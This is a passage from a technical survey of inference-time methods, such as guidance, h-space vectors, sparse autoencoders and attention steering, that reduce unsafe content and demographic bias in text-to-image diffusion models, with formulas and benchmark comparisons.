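To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues built I2P (inappropriate image prompts), the set of 4,703 prompts that other researchers later used to test UCE and MACE. The prompts come from Lexica, a website that collects Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, and cover seven categories, such as violence and self-harm. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, so a filter for bad words would miss nearly all of them. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and four settings of their method.

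| Setting | Warm-up steps | Strength $s$ | Threshold $\tau$ | Inappropriate images | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 9% | 18.76 |

Much of the remaining 9% may be false alarms, because the detector flags harmless images at about that rate. A simpler alternative, the negative prompt, replaces $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ with $\epsilon(u)$ in the ordinary guidance formula. It left 18% of the images inappropriate and changed the pictures more.

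FID worsened at every setting, but people rated the corrected image as equal to or better than the original in about 60% of comparisons. Schramowski and colleagues interpret this as a slight preference for the corrected images, though ties counted in the method's favour.

The method also reduced a demographic bias. For the prompt "japanese body", more than 75% of the unedited model's images showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. The strong setting lowered these figures to 12% and 9%. Countries whose prompts produced more nudity before the correction still tended to produce more afterwards (a correlation of 0.52).

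### Steering several concepts at once

Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *SEGA*, extended the idea to any number of concepts, each with its own sign and strength:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing)+\lambda\big[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big]+\sum_i \gamma_i,\qquad \gamma_i=\pm s_i\,m_i\odot\big[\epsilon(e_i)-\epsilon(\varnothing)\big].$$

The mask $m_i$ is 1 where the difference for concept $e_i$ is largest in absolute size and 0 elsewhere. Brack and colleagues found that 1% to 5% of the components are enough for most edits, and 10% are enough to change the artistic style. The latent of a 512-pixel Stable Diffusion image has 16,384 components, so 5% is about 800. Because each concept changes so few components, several edits can run together without much interference.

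SEGA also uses momentum, as Safe Latent Diffusion does. It keeps a running average $\nu$ of past corrections and adds part of it to the current one. If $p_t$ is the masked push at step $t$, then

$$\gamma_t = p_t + s_m\nu_t,\qquad \nu_{t+1}=\beta\,\nu_t+(1-\beta)\,\gamma_t .$$

When a component receives the same push at every step, its correction grows. With $p_t=1$ and $s_m=0.5$, the correction approaches 2, the solution of $\gamma = 1+0.5\gamma$. A push that keeps changing sign mostly cancels out in the average. Momentum also builds up during the warm-up, so an edit that starts late can still be strong.

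Brack and colleagues used SEGA to edit 250 generated faces and asked people whether each edit had worked. Adding an attribute succeeded in 95% of cases, and changing the apparent gender succeeded in every case where the raters agreed. When SEGA was used to add glasses, a smile, curls and a beard together, all four appeared in 91% of the faces. A harder combination, which included adding a hat and changing the apparent gender to female, fully succeeded in 76%. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, SEGA reduced the share of inappropriate images on the I2P benchmark from 38% to 11%.

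Guidance directions transfer less well between images than directions in the text embedding. Brack and colleagues computed a direction for "glasses" on one image and found that it worked on other images only if they started from the same random noise. A general-purpose correction therefore has to recompute its directions for each image.

Concept Algebra, the 2023 method that scored 0.43 in UCE's comparison, replaces part of the noise prediction instead of adding to it. It takes the predictions for several prompts that differ only in one concept, such as "a man" and "a woman". The differences between these predictions span a small subspace, and a matrix $P$ projects any prediction onto it. The edited prediction is

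$$(I-P)\,\epsilon(c)+P\,\epsilon(c').$$

Concept Algebra takes the gender-related part of the prediction from a second prompt $c'$ and the rest from the user's prompt. This resembles the orthogonal projection that Chuang and colleagues applied to text embeddings, except that Concept Algebra replaces the part it removes. It also needs predictions for all the extra prompts.

### Fair Diffusion: a table and a random draw

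SEGA can change a man into a woman, but balancing the images of a profession by gender means doing so in only some of them. *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) added a way to choose which ones, in a system called Fair Diffusion. The system looks up the prompt's subject in a table of biased concepts. If the prompt mentions a firefighter, for example, the table supplies the descriptions "female person" and "male person". A random draw decides which one SEGA adds and which it subtracts. An operator can set equal probabilities to aim for an even split, or choose any others.

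Friedrich and colleagues first audited Stable Diffusion 1.5 for gender bias at three points:

- **Training data.** They used CLIP to find 1.83 million images of about 150 occupations in LAION-5B, the collection from which the model's training images came. Women were less common in science and engineering and more common in the arts and caregiving.
- **CLIP.** In an association test, images of men were closer to images of engineering, and images of women were closer to images of caregiving. The effect was much larger when the test compared white men with Black women, but that comparison used only three images per group.
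- **Output.** The generated images were more skewed than the training images for 56% of occupations and less skewed for 22%. For the other 22%, the two were within four percentage points.

The 56% figure does not settle the dispute over amplification, because the audit didn't separate images whose captions mention gender. Seshadri and colleagues later showed that such captions account for part of the apparent amplification.

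Friedrich and colleagues then generated 250 images per occupation with Fair Diffusion. For all six occupations they examined individually, including firefighters, coaches and designers, the share of women was between 46% and 54%. The medians for male-dominated and female-dominated occupations also fell in this range, although some occupations remained well outside it. "Dishwasher" was a special case because the model mostly drew the appliance. Adding one gender without subtracting the other worked less well, and the model hardly responded to "non-binary person".

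### Weak guidance and the starting noise

In *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked why the same prompt sometimes produces the less common gender. Since the prompt is fixed, the difference must come from the random noise. They generated pictures of female CEOs, added noise to them, and used the noisy images as starting points for the neutral prompt "A photo of a CEO". This produced more women than starting from fresh noise. The same test gave similar results for doctors, nurses and teachers.

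They conclude that the starting noises that lead to a minority attribute cluster in regions. The evidence is indirect. The share of women rose, which could not have happened if the added noise had erased the pictures completely, because the new starting points would then have been ordinary random noise. The test therefore shows that starting points with a faint trace of a woman's picture tend to produce women, but not how much of the noise space such regions occupy.

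Weaker guidance from the prompt might let more images end up in those regions. Lowering the guidance scale $\lambda$ did reduce bias, as Roos and colleagues also found. Adding random noise to the text embedding reduced it too, but both changes made the images match their prompts less well.

Kim and colleagues therefore designed a more selective method, which they call weak guidance. They subtract the embedding of an empty text from that of "female" or "male", chosen at random, and add the result to the prompt's embedding. The addition starts at the end marker, the token that *MIST* also uses, so the vectors for the prompt's own words don't change. The sampler uses the altered embedding at first and then alternates it with the original. The altered embedding affects the image through the ordinary guidance formula.

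The table compares this method with Fair Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,000 images per profession and the prompt "A photo of a …". The target is 50%.

| Profession and rarer gender | Unedited | Fair Diffusion | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO, women | 3.0% | 45.2% | 38.9% |
| Doctor, women | 8.1% | 50.2% | 33.4% |
| Pilot, women | 15.0% | 73.9% | 40.8% |
| Technician, women | 0.7% | 55.3% | 16.4% |
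| Fashion designer, men | 7.8% | 33.3% | 45.1% |
| Librarian, men | 19.4% | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| Teacher, men | 22.2% | 20.5% | 49.2% |
| Nurse, men | 0.7% | 16.2% | 3.9% |

On average, both methods reduced Δ from 0.81 to about 0.33. Fair Diffusion came closer to the target in three of the four professions where the model favours men, and weak guidance came closer in three of the four where the model favours women.

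When the prompt asked for a man, as in "a photo of a male pilot", only 47% of Fair Diffusion's images across the eight professions showed one. A random draw steers half the images towards women, so this steering must have overridden the prompt almost every time. Prompts for women still produced women in 91% of images, probably because Fair Diffusion pushes more strongly towards women than towards men. With weak guidance, at least 90% of images showed the requested gender in every profession, whether the prompt asked for a man or a woman. A lookup table that skipped prompts with a stated gender would prevent Fair Diffusion from overriding them. It would also prevent the human-looking giraffes that appeared when Kim and colleagues applied Fair Diffusion to captions without people.

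The advantage of weak guidance disappears in a broader test in Kim and colleagues' appendix. The test covers 35 professions and five other wordings, such as "a CEO laughing". Averaging their figures for the individual professions gives a Δ of 0.65 for the unedited model, 0.63 for weak guidance and 0.27 for Fair Diffusion. With weak guidance, the share of women among CEOs rose only from 3% to 6%. The method is therefore gentle partly because it has very little effect with most prompts.

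### Replacing the fixed table

A table covers only the concepts that someone thought to put in it. Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, give this task to a language model, which reads the prompt and lists attributes that the generator is likely to fill in with a bias. The method then draws a value $z$ for an attribute from a chosen distribution and appends it to the prompt, as in "a portrait photo of a computer programmer, gender: non-binary". The distribution is

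$$p(z\mid y)=\frac{\exp\big(s(y,z)/T\big)}{\sum_{z'}\exp\big(s(y,z')/T\big)},$$

where $y$ is the prompt, $s$ scores how well a value fits it, and the temperature $T$ controls how even the draw is. One option is to set $s$ to the logarithm of a group's actual share of the profession. If 31% of chief executives are women, $T=1$ gives a 31% chance of "female", $T=2$ gives 40%, and very high values approach an even split. The formula leaves the choice of target to the operator.

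Sakurai and Sato's method samples the attribute $z$ first and then an image to match it, which gives the intended proportions as long as the generator follows the extended prompt. They derive the method from the guidance formula by assuming that the image carries no information about $z$ beyond what the prompt does. The method doesn't need this assumption, which can't be true of a portrait and its subject's gender.

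Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *FairGen*, use a language model to rewrite the prompt in two versions, $c_1$ and $c_2$, that differ only in the attribute. "A computer programmer works hard in office" becomes one sentence about a woman and one about a man. The guided prediction is

$$w\,\epsilon(c) \pm (1-w)\,\big[\epsilon(c_1)-\epsilon(c_2)\big],$$

where $w$ lies between 0 and 1. Because the two descriptions contain the whole scene, the direction suits the prompt better than a generic "female person" would. Kang and colleagues trained the language model in two stages, first to write pairs in the right format and then to prefer pairs that reduced bias without harming the images.

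The system uses a memory, rather than a random draw, to choose the sign. The memory groups similar prompts and records what the generator has produced for each group, and the system chooses the sign that brings this record closer to the target. This reduces chance variation, since with fair coin tosses only about a quarter of ten-image batches would contain exactly five women. The memory has to store embeddings of users' prompts, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge is a privacy problem.

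On its own benchmark, which includes longer prompts that describe scenes, FairGen lowered Stable Diffusion 2's gender bias score from 0.734 to 0.231, while Fair Diffusion only reached 0.714. On a simpler benchmark of occupations, Fair Diffusion reduced bias by about a third. The ranking is more informative than the scores, which can't come from the formula as printed. That formula measures the distance from the target share, and no share can be more than 0.5 away from an even split.

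Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025) introduced a simpler method, DeCoDi, in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*. It uses Safe Latent Diffusion's formula without the threshold, and replaces the description of unsafe content with a description of the dominant group. For nurses, GPT-4o wrote this description as a list that included "woman", "long hair", "makeup" and "nurturing demeanor". Two people labelled 200 images for each profession before and after the correction.

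| Profession in SDXL | Attribute to reduce | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Female | 99.5% | 13.0% |
| Firefighter | White | 88.5% | 11.3% |
| CEO | Elderly | 55.8% | 0.5% |

DeCoDi mostly replaced one skew with another. After correction, 87% of the nurses were men and 87.5% of the CEOs were young. This happened because DeCoDi steers every image the same way, without any random selection. Steering only about 57% of the nurse images, chosen at random, would have produced an even split. Other attributes also changed; the share of young nurses, for example, fell from 72% to 10%.

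### Steering with feedback from CLIP

None of these methods checks whether an individual image is responding. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, add such a check. At a given step, their method removes all the predicted noise at once, which gives a rough estimate of the finished picture. With $\bar\alpha_t$ as a number from the noise schedule, the estimate is

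$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

The decoder turns this into an image $I$, which CLIP compares with the target description, say "a female person", and its opposite. The method then adjusts a vector $d$, which it adds to the text embedding, to reduce the loss

$$L=-w_1\log p_{\text{target}}+w_2\,\big[1-\mathrm{sim}(I,c)\big]+w_3\|d\|^2 .$$

Here $p_{\text{target}}$ is the probability CLIP assigns to the target description. The second term keeps the image close to the prompt, and the third keeps the change to the embedding small. After each adjustment, the next denoising step uses the new embedding.

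The method uses a quick preview of each image to choose its target. CLIP ranks the previews by apparent gender, and the method steers the half that looks more male towards "male" and the other half towards "female", so images tend to move in the direction they already lean. Ranking requires a batch of images, so a service that receives one request at a time would need another way to choose targets.

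Kim, Kim and Baik tested six professions on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The score for gender imbalance fell from 0.85 to 0.26, and the score for race fell from 0.63 to 0.15. A separate classifier, FairFace, labelled the images, so the evaluation did not rely on CLIP, which had guided their generation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the gender score fell from 0.73 to 0.09, while Fair Diffusion scored 0.79, slightly worse than no correction.

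The effect on image quality is less clear. FID improved from 259 to 226 in the main test but worsened from 275 to 304 with a different prompt wording. The second comparison may be faulty, because its figures for unedited Stable Diffusion 2.1 match those the paper gives elsewhere for version 1.5.

### Timing, cost and image quality

Chakraborty and colleagues found that the early steps tend to determine gender, but guiding the image only briefly at the start is probably not enough to reduce bias, because the later steps still follow the biased prompt and pull the image back. Kang and colleagues got their worst bias score, 0.496, when they guided only the first quarter of the steps. Guiding the middle quarter gave 0.231, and guiding the last quarter gave 0.276 but produced images that matched their prompts less well. Kim, Kim and Baik likewise found that a single early adjustment barely changed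 the imbalance (0.81, compared with 0.82 for the unedited model), while repeated adjustments between 10% and 50% of the way through reduced it to 0.29.

Ordinary guidance needs two noise predictions per step. For each method, the table shows how many predictions its formula requires and what someone has to specify in advance.

| Method | Noise predictions per step | What someone must specify |
|---|---|---|
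| Safe Latent Diffusion | 3 | The unsafe concepts |
| Fair Diffusion | 4 | The biased subjects and both genders |
| Weak guidance | 2 | The attribute values |
| FairT2I | 2, plus a language model | The target distribution |
| FairGen | 4 while guidance is active, plus a language model | The attribute and its target shares |
| DeCoDi | 3 | The dominant group in each profession |
| CLIP-guided optimization | 2, plus repeated gradient calculations | The attribute values and target shares |

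DeCoDi's third prediction adds about half to the network's computation at each step, although Kupssinskü and colleagues call the overhead negligible. CLIP-guided optimization has a much larger overhead. On one graphics card, it raised the time per image from 3.2 to 37.3 seconds and memory use from 3.6 to 9.9 gigabytes. In the time it takes to make one corrected image, an operator could generate 11 ordinary ones and choose among them, although that wouldn't help with a prompt that almost never produces the rarer group.

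Stronger steering usually reduces image quality or accuracy somewhat, depending on the mask or loss. When Kim, Kim and Baik optimized only for the target gender, the match to the prompt was 28.7 on their CLIP-based scale. Adding the term that preserves the profession raised it to 30.1 and slightly reduced the imbalance. FairGen's CLIP score on Stable Diffusion 2 was 0.270, close to the unedited model's 0.276, while Fair Diffusion's was 0.260.

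Every method also depends on words that the generator has learned to depict. FairT2I can propose an attribute that isn't in any table, but appending "gender: non-binary" to a prompt has little effect if the model has barely learned what the phrase should look like.

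## Can steering directions be found in the network's hidden layers?

Guidance has to recompute its directions for every image. Directions in the noise-prediction network's hidden layers transfer better between images, so a developer can find a direction once and then add it when generating later images, with almost no extra computation.

Most of these methods work in h-space, the activations at the narrowest layer of a U-Net. For a 512-pixel image, Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a latent grid of 64 by 64 positions, with 4 numbers at each. The U-Net shrinks this grid to 8 by 8 at its narrowest layer, where it stores 1,280 numbers per position.

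### Why a shift in h-space changes the meaning

Kwon, Jeong and Uh found in *Diffusion Models Already Have A Semantic Latent Space* that adding the same vector in h-space changes different images in much the same way, for example by adding a smile. A larger multiple of the vector makes the change stronger, and roughly the same vector works at every denoising step.

Each position in the 8 by 8 grid corresponds to a 64 by 64 block of pixels, which is too coarse for exact outlines. Finer detail bypasses the middle of the U-Net through skip connections, which link its first half directly to its second. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that h-space determines most of an image's high-level content but not the whole image. This is probably why a shift in h-space can change a facial expression and leave the pose and background mostly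 unchanged.

Kwon and colleagues also had to change the update rule. When the sampler adds no fresh noise, each step combines the predicted noise $\epsilon$ with $\hat x_0$, the same estimate of the finished picture that CLIP-guided optimization uses:

$$x_{t-1}=p\,\hat x_0+q\,\epsilon,\qquad\text{where } p=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\ \text{ and }\ q=\sqrt{1-p^2}.$$

Each denoising step subtracts the predicted noise when calculating $\hat x_0$ and adds it back in the second term, so most of any change to the noise cancels out. If $\bar\alpha_t=0.50$ and $\bar\alpha_{t-1}=0.52$, raising $\epsilon$ by 1 lowers the first term by 0.72 and raises the second by 0.69. Asyrp, the method of Kwon and colleagues, uses the shifted activations for $\hat x_0$ and the original ones for the second term, so the full 0.72 takes effect. According to *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), Asyrp applies the shift only in the early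 steps and adds fresh noise in the last ones.

Other early methods looked for the directions along which h-space activations vary most. Someone then has to inspect each direction to learn what it does, and may find none that controls the attribute they want.

### Learning the vector for a missing word

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, found a way to learn a vector for any concept the generator can already draw. For "female", it works as follows:

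1. Generate 1,000 images from a prompt that names the concept, such as "a photo of a woman".
2. Shorten the prompt to "a photo of a person".
3. Add noise to one of the images and have the U-Net predict that noise from the shortened prompt, with a vector $c$ added to the h-space activations.
4. Adjust $c$ to reduce the error, and repeat for 10,000 training steps.

If $x_t^+$ is a noisy copy of an image of a woman and $y^-$ is the shortened prompt, the learned vector is

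$$c^*=\arg\min_c\sum_{x,t}\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t^+,t,y^-,c)\big\|^2 .$$

The model's weights stay frozen, so only $c$ can supply the information that the shortened prompt lacks. The method doesn't need Asyrp's special update rule because it trains $c$ to change the noise prediction much as the missing word would, and words already affect the image under the ordinary rule.

The vector can also encode anything else that the images share and the prompt omits. The vectors that Li, Shen and colleagues learned from celebrity photographs also encoded centred faces, because most of the photographs had them. *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing* (2025) raises this as a general objection to directions learned from sampled images, and derives its directions from the model's weights instead. A "female" vector learned from Stable Diffusion's images of women probably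 contains some of the model's stereotypes about how women look.

To balance gender, the method picks the "male" or "female" vector at random for each image and adds it at every step. The vectors come from prompts about "a person", so they don't have to be tuned for each profession, as UCE requires. Li, Shen and colleagues tested them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 36 professions and 150 images of each, and CLIP labelled the images. The table gives average Δ. For race, which had three groups, Δ uses the group whose share is furthest from a third.

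| Test | Unedited | UCE | h-space vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gender, "successful" added to the prompt | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Race | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Race, "successful" added to the prompt | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The vectors did about as well as UCE on plain prompts and much better when the prompt contained another biased word. UCE corrects the words on its edit list, whereas an h-space vector acts on the developing image regardless of the prompt's wording.

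Steering had little effect on some professions. Δ for gender fell from 0.92 to 0.00 for doctors, but only from 1.00 to 0.80 for construction workers, which is a 90/10 split. Hairdressers, housekeepers, receptionists and nurses also stayed above 0.6, while UCE brought all five professions down to 0.41 or less. Sheriffs also started at 1.00 but fell to 0.08, so a strong initial skew doesn't explain the failures. Every vector had the same strength. Tuning it for each profession might help, but that would give up the method's main convenience.

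The vectors can also be combined. With an age vector added to each image, the average Δ for gender was 0.12, so the two attributes interfered little overall. However, the gender Δ for labourers rose from 0.12 to 0.26.

### Vectors against unsafe content

To make generated images safer, Li, Shen and colleagues learned vectors for the absence of a concept. They generated images from "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as a negative prompt, then trained a vector to reproduce those images without the negative prompt. This "anti-sexual" vector reduced the share of inappropriate images on sexual prompts from 37% to 22%. Learning a "sexual" vector and subtracting it reduced the share only to 30%.

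On the full I2P benchmark, anti-sexual and anti-violence vectors together lowered the share of unsafe images from 41% to 27%. Safe Latent Diffusion alone lowered it to 20%, and adding the vectors lowered it further to 16%. On ordinary captions, FID rose from 14.09 to 15.98, and CLIP score fell slightly, from 31.33 to 31.03. Vectors for further harms, such as hate and self-harm, removed more unsafe content but made the images match their prompts less closely.

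The vectors can also help a model follow a user's restrictions. Generators handle negation poorly, and 46% of images from prompts with phrases such as "no violence" were still violent. Adding the anti-violence vector reduced this to 32%.

### Balancing groups that nobody has named

All these vectors require someone to name the attribute first. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes SelfDebias, which looks for groups in the images instead. The method generates 2,000 images from one prompt and saves their h-space activations. Clustering the activations directly gave groups that did not match gender, so SelfDebias first trains a small network to convert each activation into CLIP's vector for the finished image. It then clusters the converted vectors and splits large clusters into smaller ones.

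When SelfDebias generates a new batch, it estimates how strongly each image belongs to each cluster and averages the results. If $P_j$ is the batch's average for cluster $j$ and $U_j$ is the target share, the loss is

$$L=\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{U_j},\qquad \tilde h=h-\gamma\,\nabla_h L .$$

The loss is zero when the batch matches the target. With two clusters and an even target, an 80/20 batch has a loss of 0.19. The second formula shifts each image's activations $h$ a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the shift.

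The loss depends only on the average, so two androgynous faces can satisfy it as well as one man and one woman. The share of men in the published examples rose from 22% to 44%, which suggests that making faces androgynous is not the method's main effect. But a single image could match an even target only by falling between the clusters, so the method suits batches better than individual requests.

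The paper measures imbalance by fairness discrepancy (FD), the straight-line distance between the groups' observed shares and equal shares. For two groups, FD equals Δ divided by $\sqrt2$. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, two clusters emerged that largely matched gender, and balancing them lowered FD for gender from 0.317 to 0.009. Image quality did not decline, as FID went from 72.4 to 70.5.

Finer clusters also lowered FD for race, from 0.387 to 0.237, and for age, from 0.488 to 0.272. UCE, which needs the groups' names, had an FD of 0.254 for race and 0.238 for age. The finer clusters account for the FID of 87.1 in the earlier comparison with UCE.

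### When a cluster is not a social group

An even spread over clusters can still be uneven over groups of people. Of the five clusters in the finer clustering of faces, one contained mainly men, another mainly people with darker skin, and a third mainly people with Asian features, while the other two were mixed.

The way the clusters split also affects the target. SelfDebias gives a cluster the weight $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the number of times the algorithm has split it off from a larger one. If there are two main clusters and one splits in half, the weights are 1, ½ and ½, and each main cluster keeps half of the target. If one of those halves splits again, the weights become 1, ½, ⅓ and ⅓. The divided cluster's share then rises to 54%, for reasons unrelated to fairness.

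Some clusters are unrelated to social groups. For "a peaceful moment", 20 of 32 images showed scenes without people, and SelfDebias reduced this to 16. SelfDebias also raised the share of humanoids among images of "a fantasy creature" from 30% to 40%, and increased the number of burgers in a set of images of food on a table from one to five.

The paper presents these as successes at correcting biases that are hard to define. They show that the method can diversify images without labels, but it isn't clear that half of all peaceful scenes should contain people, and a user may well prefer an empty lake. SelfDebias can't distinguish a stereotype from the ordinary meaning of a prompt, so someone still has to inspect the clusters and decide which to balance. The paper acknowledges that clusters may not match concepts people recognise, and that the method can only balance what the model already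 generates.

Preparation takes 3.6 hours for each family of prompts, though the clusters for "a photo of a person" also worked for occupations. Generating an image takes 3.3 seconds instead of 1.8.

### Shifting the starting noise

The starting noise can carry a steering direction too. Kim, Kim and colleagues found that noise containing a faint trace of a woman's picture produced more images of women. López Olmos, Neophytou and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Directions*, created such a trace deliberately in SDXL. They generated 50 images of men and 50 of women, saved the latents partway through, and used a linear classifier to find the plane that best separated the two sets. The direction $d$ perpendicular to this plane points from "man" to "woman", and the method adds $\omega d$ to the starting noise, where $\omega$ sets the strength.

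For "doctor", the share of women rose from 0% to 52%. For firefighters, engineers and librarians, the direction shifted the share by only 8, 3 and 2 percentage points. López Olmos and colleagues expect better-chosen directions to help. The small training set may be part of the problem. Each latent contains tens of thousands of numbers, so some plane will almost always separate 100 latents into two groups, whatever they represent.

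Steering along a direction for darker skin raised the share of Black men among images of men from 8% to 95%. The test was meant to find the largest possible shift, not to balance the images. Very high steering strengths distorted the images.

### Directions from examples

*LatentCompass*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also uses example images and needs no training. It uses a closed-form solution to build a small space in which each attribute has its own axis, at right angles to the others. It then calculates the best shift in that space and applies the corresponding change in the generator's latent space.

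Examples can define an attribute that is hard to put into words, such as how attractive a judge would find a picture. The right angles between the axes are meant to reduce entanglement, since moving along one axis doesn't change the coordinates on the others. The paper reports a 100% reduction in stereotypes, a 58% reduction in unsafe content and an average gain of 27% in aesthetic quality. It also reports editing faces without changing other attributes.

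### Separating mixed activations

Entanglement is a persistent problem for methods that add a single vector. *SphereEdit* (Konate, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit to someone's lipstick that also changes their skin tone. One cause is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It rewrites an activation $h$ as a much longer list of features $s$, keeps only the $k$ largest and then reconstructs the activation:

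$$s=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,s+b .$$

Training adjusts the matrices to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, many come to represent something recognisable.

Suppose two neurons encode a moustache as $(0.6,0.8)$ and a smile as $(0,1)$. A smiling man with a moustache then has the activation $(0.6,1.8)$. Doubling the second neuron's value gives $(0.6,3.6)$, which is the same moustache with 2.8 times the smile. An autoencoder that has learned the two features can double the moustache alone, which gives $(1.2,2.6)$.

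### DiffLens: finding and scaling bias features

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a sparse autoencoder in h-space. Their method, DiffLens, turns Stable Diffusion's activations into 5,120 features, of which 32 are active at a time. To find the ones that matter for gender, it uses a small classifier that estimates from the features how likely an image is to show, say, a man. If $F$ is that probability and $s'$ is a baseline, often zero, the attribution score of feature $i$ is

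$$S_i=(s_i-s_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(s'+a(s-s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,da .$$

The integral is the average sensitivity of $F$ to the feature as all the features grow from the baseline to their actual values. If a feature goes from 0 to 2 and the average sensitivity is 0.1, it accounts for 0.2 of the probability. DiffLens adds up the scores over 1,000 images and keeps the 30 highest-scoring features.

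During generation, DiffLens multiplies the selected features by about 1.4 to 1.5 for gender and by up to 5 for race. It picks the group to strengthen at random for each batch. It adds only the resulting change, $W_{\text{dec}}(s_{\text{new}}-s)$, to the original activation, so anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct stays in the image.

Shi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion by generating 500 images each of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists. They also ran the method of Li, Shen and colleagues. The table gives FD, where lower is better.

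| Attribute | Unedited | Learned h-space vectors | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 0.564 | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| Age (3 groups) | 0.752 | 0.052 | 0.049 |
| Race (4 groups) | 0.558 | 0.175 | 0.401 |

DiffLens came close to balancing gender and age but was much less effective for race. Its images stayed closer to the originals than images made with the learned vectors did, with CLIP similarities of 0.85 to 0.91 compared with 0.81 to 0.82. The highest similarity was for race, where DiffLens corrected least, and the researchers point out that a method that changes images little will score well on this measure. FID improved for gender and age and hardly changed for race.

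### Do the features cause the bias?

A high attribution score shows only that the classifier is sensitive to a feature, so Shi and colleagues tested whether the features change the picture by scaling them and generating new images. P2, a face generator that takes no prompt, produced about 30% male faces, and scaling could raise this to 70%. Smiles and glasses usually remained. Scaling single features changed details such as hair length, moustaches and whether the person faced the camera.

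They also compared different ways of choosing what to scale in P2:

| What the method scales | FD for gender | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.226 | 33.38 |
| The most active neurons | 0.190 | 34.27 |
| The most active autoencoder features | 0.303 | 32.70 |
| Neurons with the highest attribution scores | 0.072 | 41.68 |
| Autoencoder features with the highest attribution scores | 0.002 | 31.93 |

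Scaling the most active features instead of the selected ones made the imbalance worse, which is good evidence that the selected features influence gender. Attribution accounts for most of the improvement in balance, and the autoencoder mainly preserves image quality.

However, a single feature can affect more than one social attribute. A feature for side-on poses changed both apparent age and apparent gender, because the model associates such poses with older men. Shi and colleagues also report that some racial features are hard to identify precisely and that strong edits reduce image quality. The study's fixed categories leave out non-binary and mixed-race people.

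### A sparse autoencoder in the text encoder

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, applied the idea to a hidden layer of the CLIP text encoder. They trained the autoencoder on 257,478 short biographies from 28 occupations. For each occupation, they averaged the features for men, $\mu_m$, and for women, $\mu_f$, and used the difference to correct the activation $z$ of the job word:

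$$z'=z+\gamma\,W_{\text{dec}}(\mu_m-\mu_f).$$

For a job outside the 28, the method uses a weighted mix of the stored differences.

The effect was small. Across 83 professions in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the majority gender's average share fell from 85.2% to 83.5%. With ten images per profession, choosing each person's gender at random with equal probability would have given about 62%. The paper states that its method had the lowest skew on every model, but in Stable Diffusion 2.1 the majority gender's average share was 82.5% with its method and 76.6% with Debias-VL.

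One reason may be that the strength $\gamma$ in the formula is always negative, so the correction moves every profession towards women, including nurses, whose images need correcting towards men.

The method did little damage in most models. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images showing the wrong gender when the prompt named one fell from 0.84% to 0.06%. CLIP scores barely changed in any model. But in SDXL, the Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied images, dropped from 13.79 to 10.25. Wu, Wang and colleagues note that their data limit the method to two genders.

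### Networks without a narrow middle

Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use transformers, which have no narrow middle layer and so no h-space. The developers of SelfDebias suggest using the transformer's hidden states for image tokens instead, but did not test this. *Responsible Text-to-Image Diffusion*, also presented at ICML in 2026, adds learned concept vectors to the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. It found that these heads represent attributes nearly linearly, much as h-space does. It also reports that the vectors greatly improved fairness on SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt and FLUX.

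## What does steering the attention layers add?

U-Nets and transformers both contain attention layers, so a method that steers them doesn't need a narrow middle layer. TIME and UCE edit the weights of the cross-attention layers, but the methods below mostly leave the weights unchanged and alter an attention layer's output during image generation.

### Building a direction from pairs of prompts

Gaintseva, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, compute a steering direction for a concept as follows:

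1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man".
2. Generate an image from each prompt and save the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step.
3. Average each output over all positions in the picture, and then over the prompts.
4. Subtract the average without the concept from the average with it.

The result is one vector $s$ for each layer and step. To add the concept, CASteer adds $\alpha s$ to the output $h$ at every position and rescales the sum to the original length of $h$.

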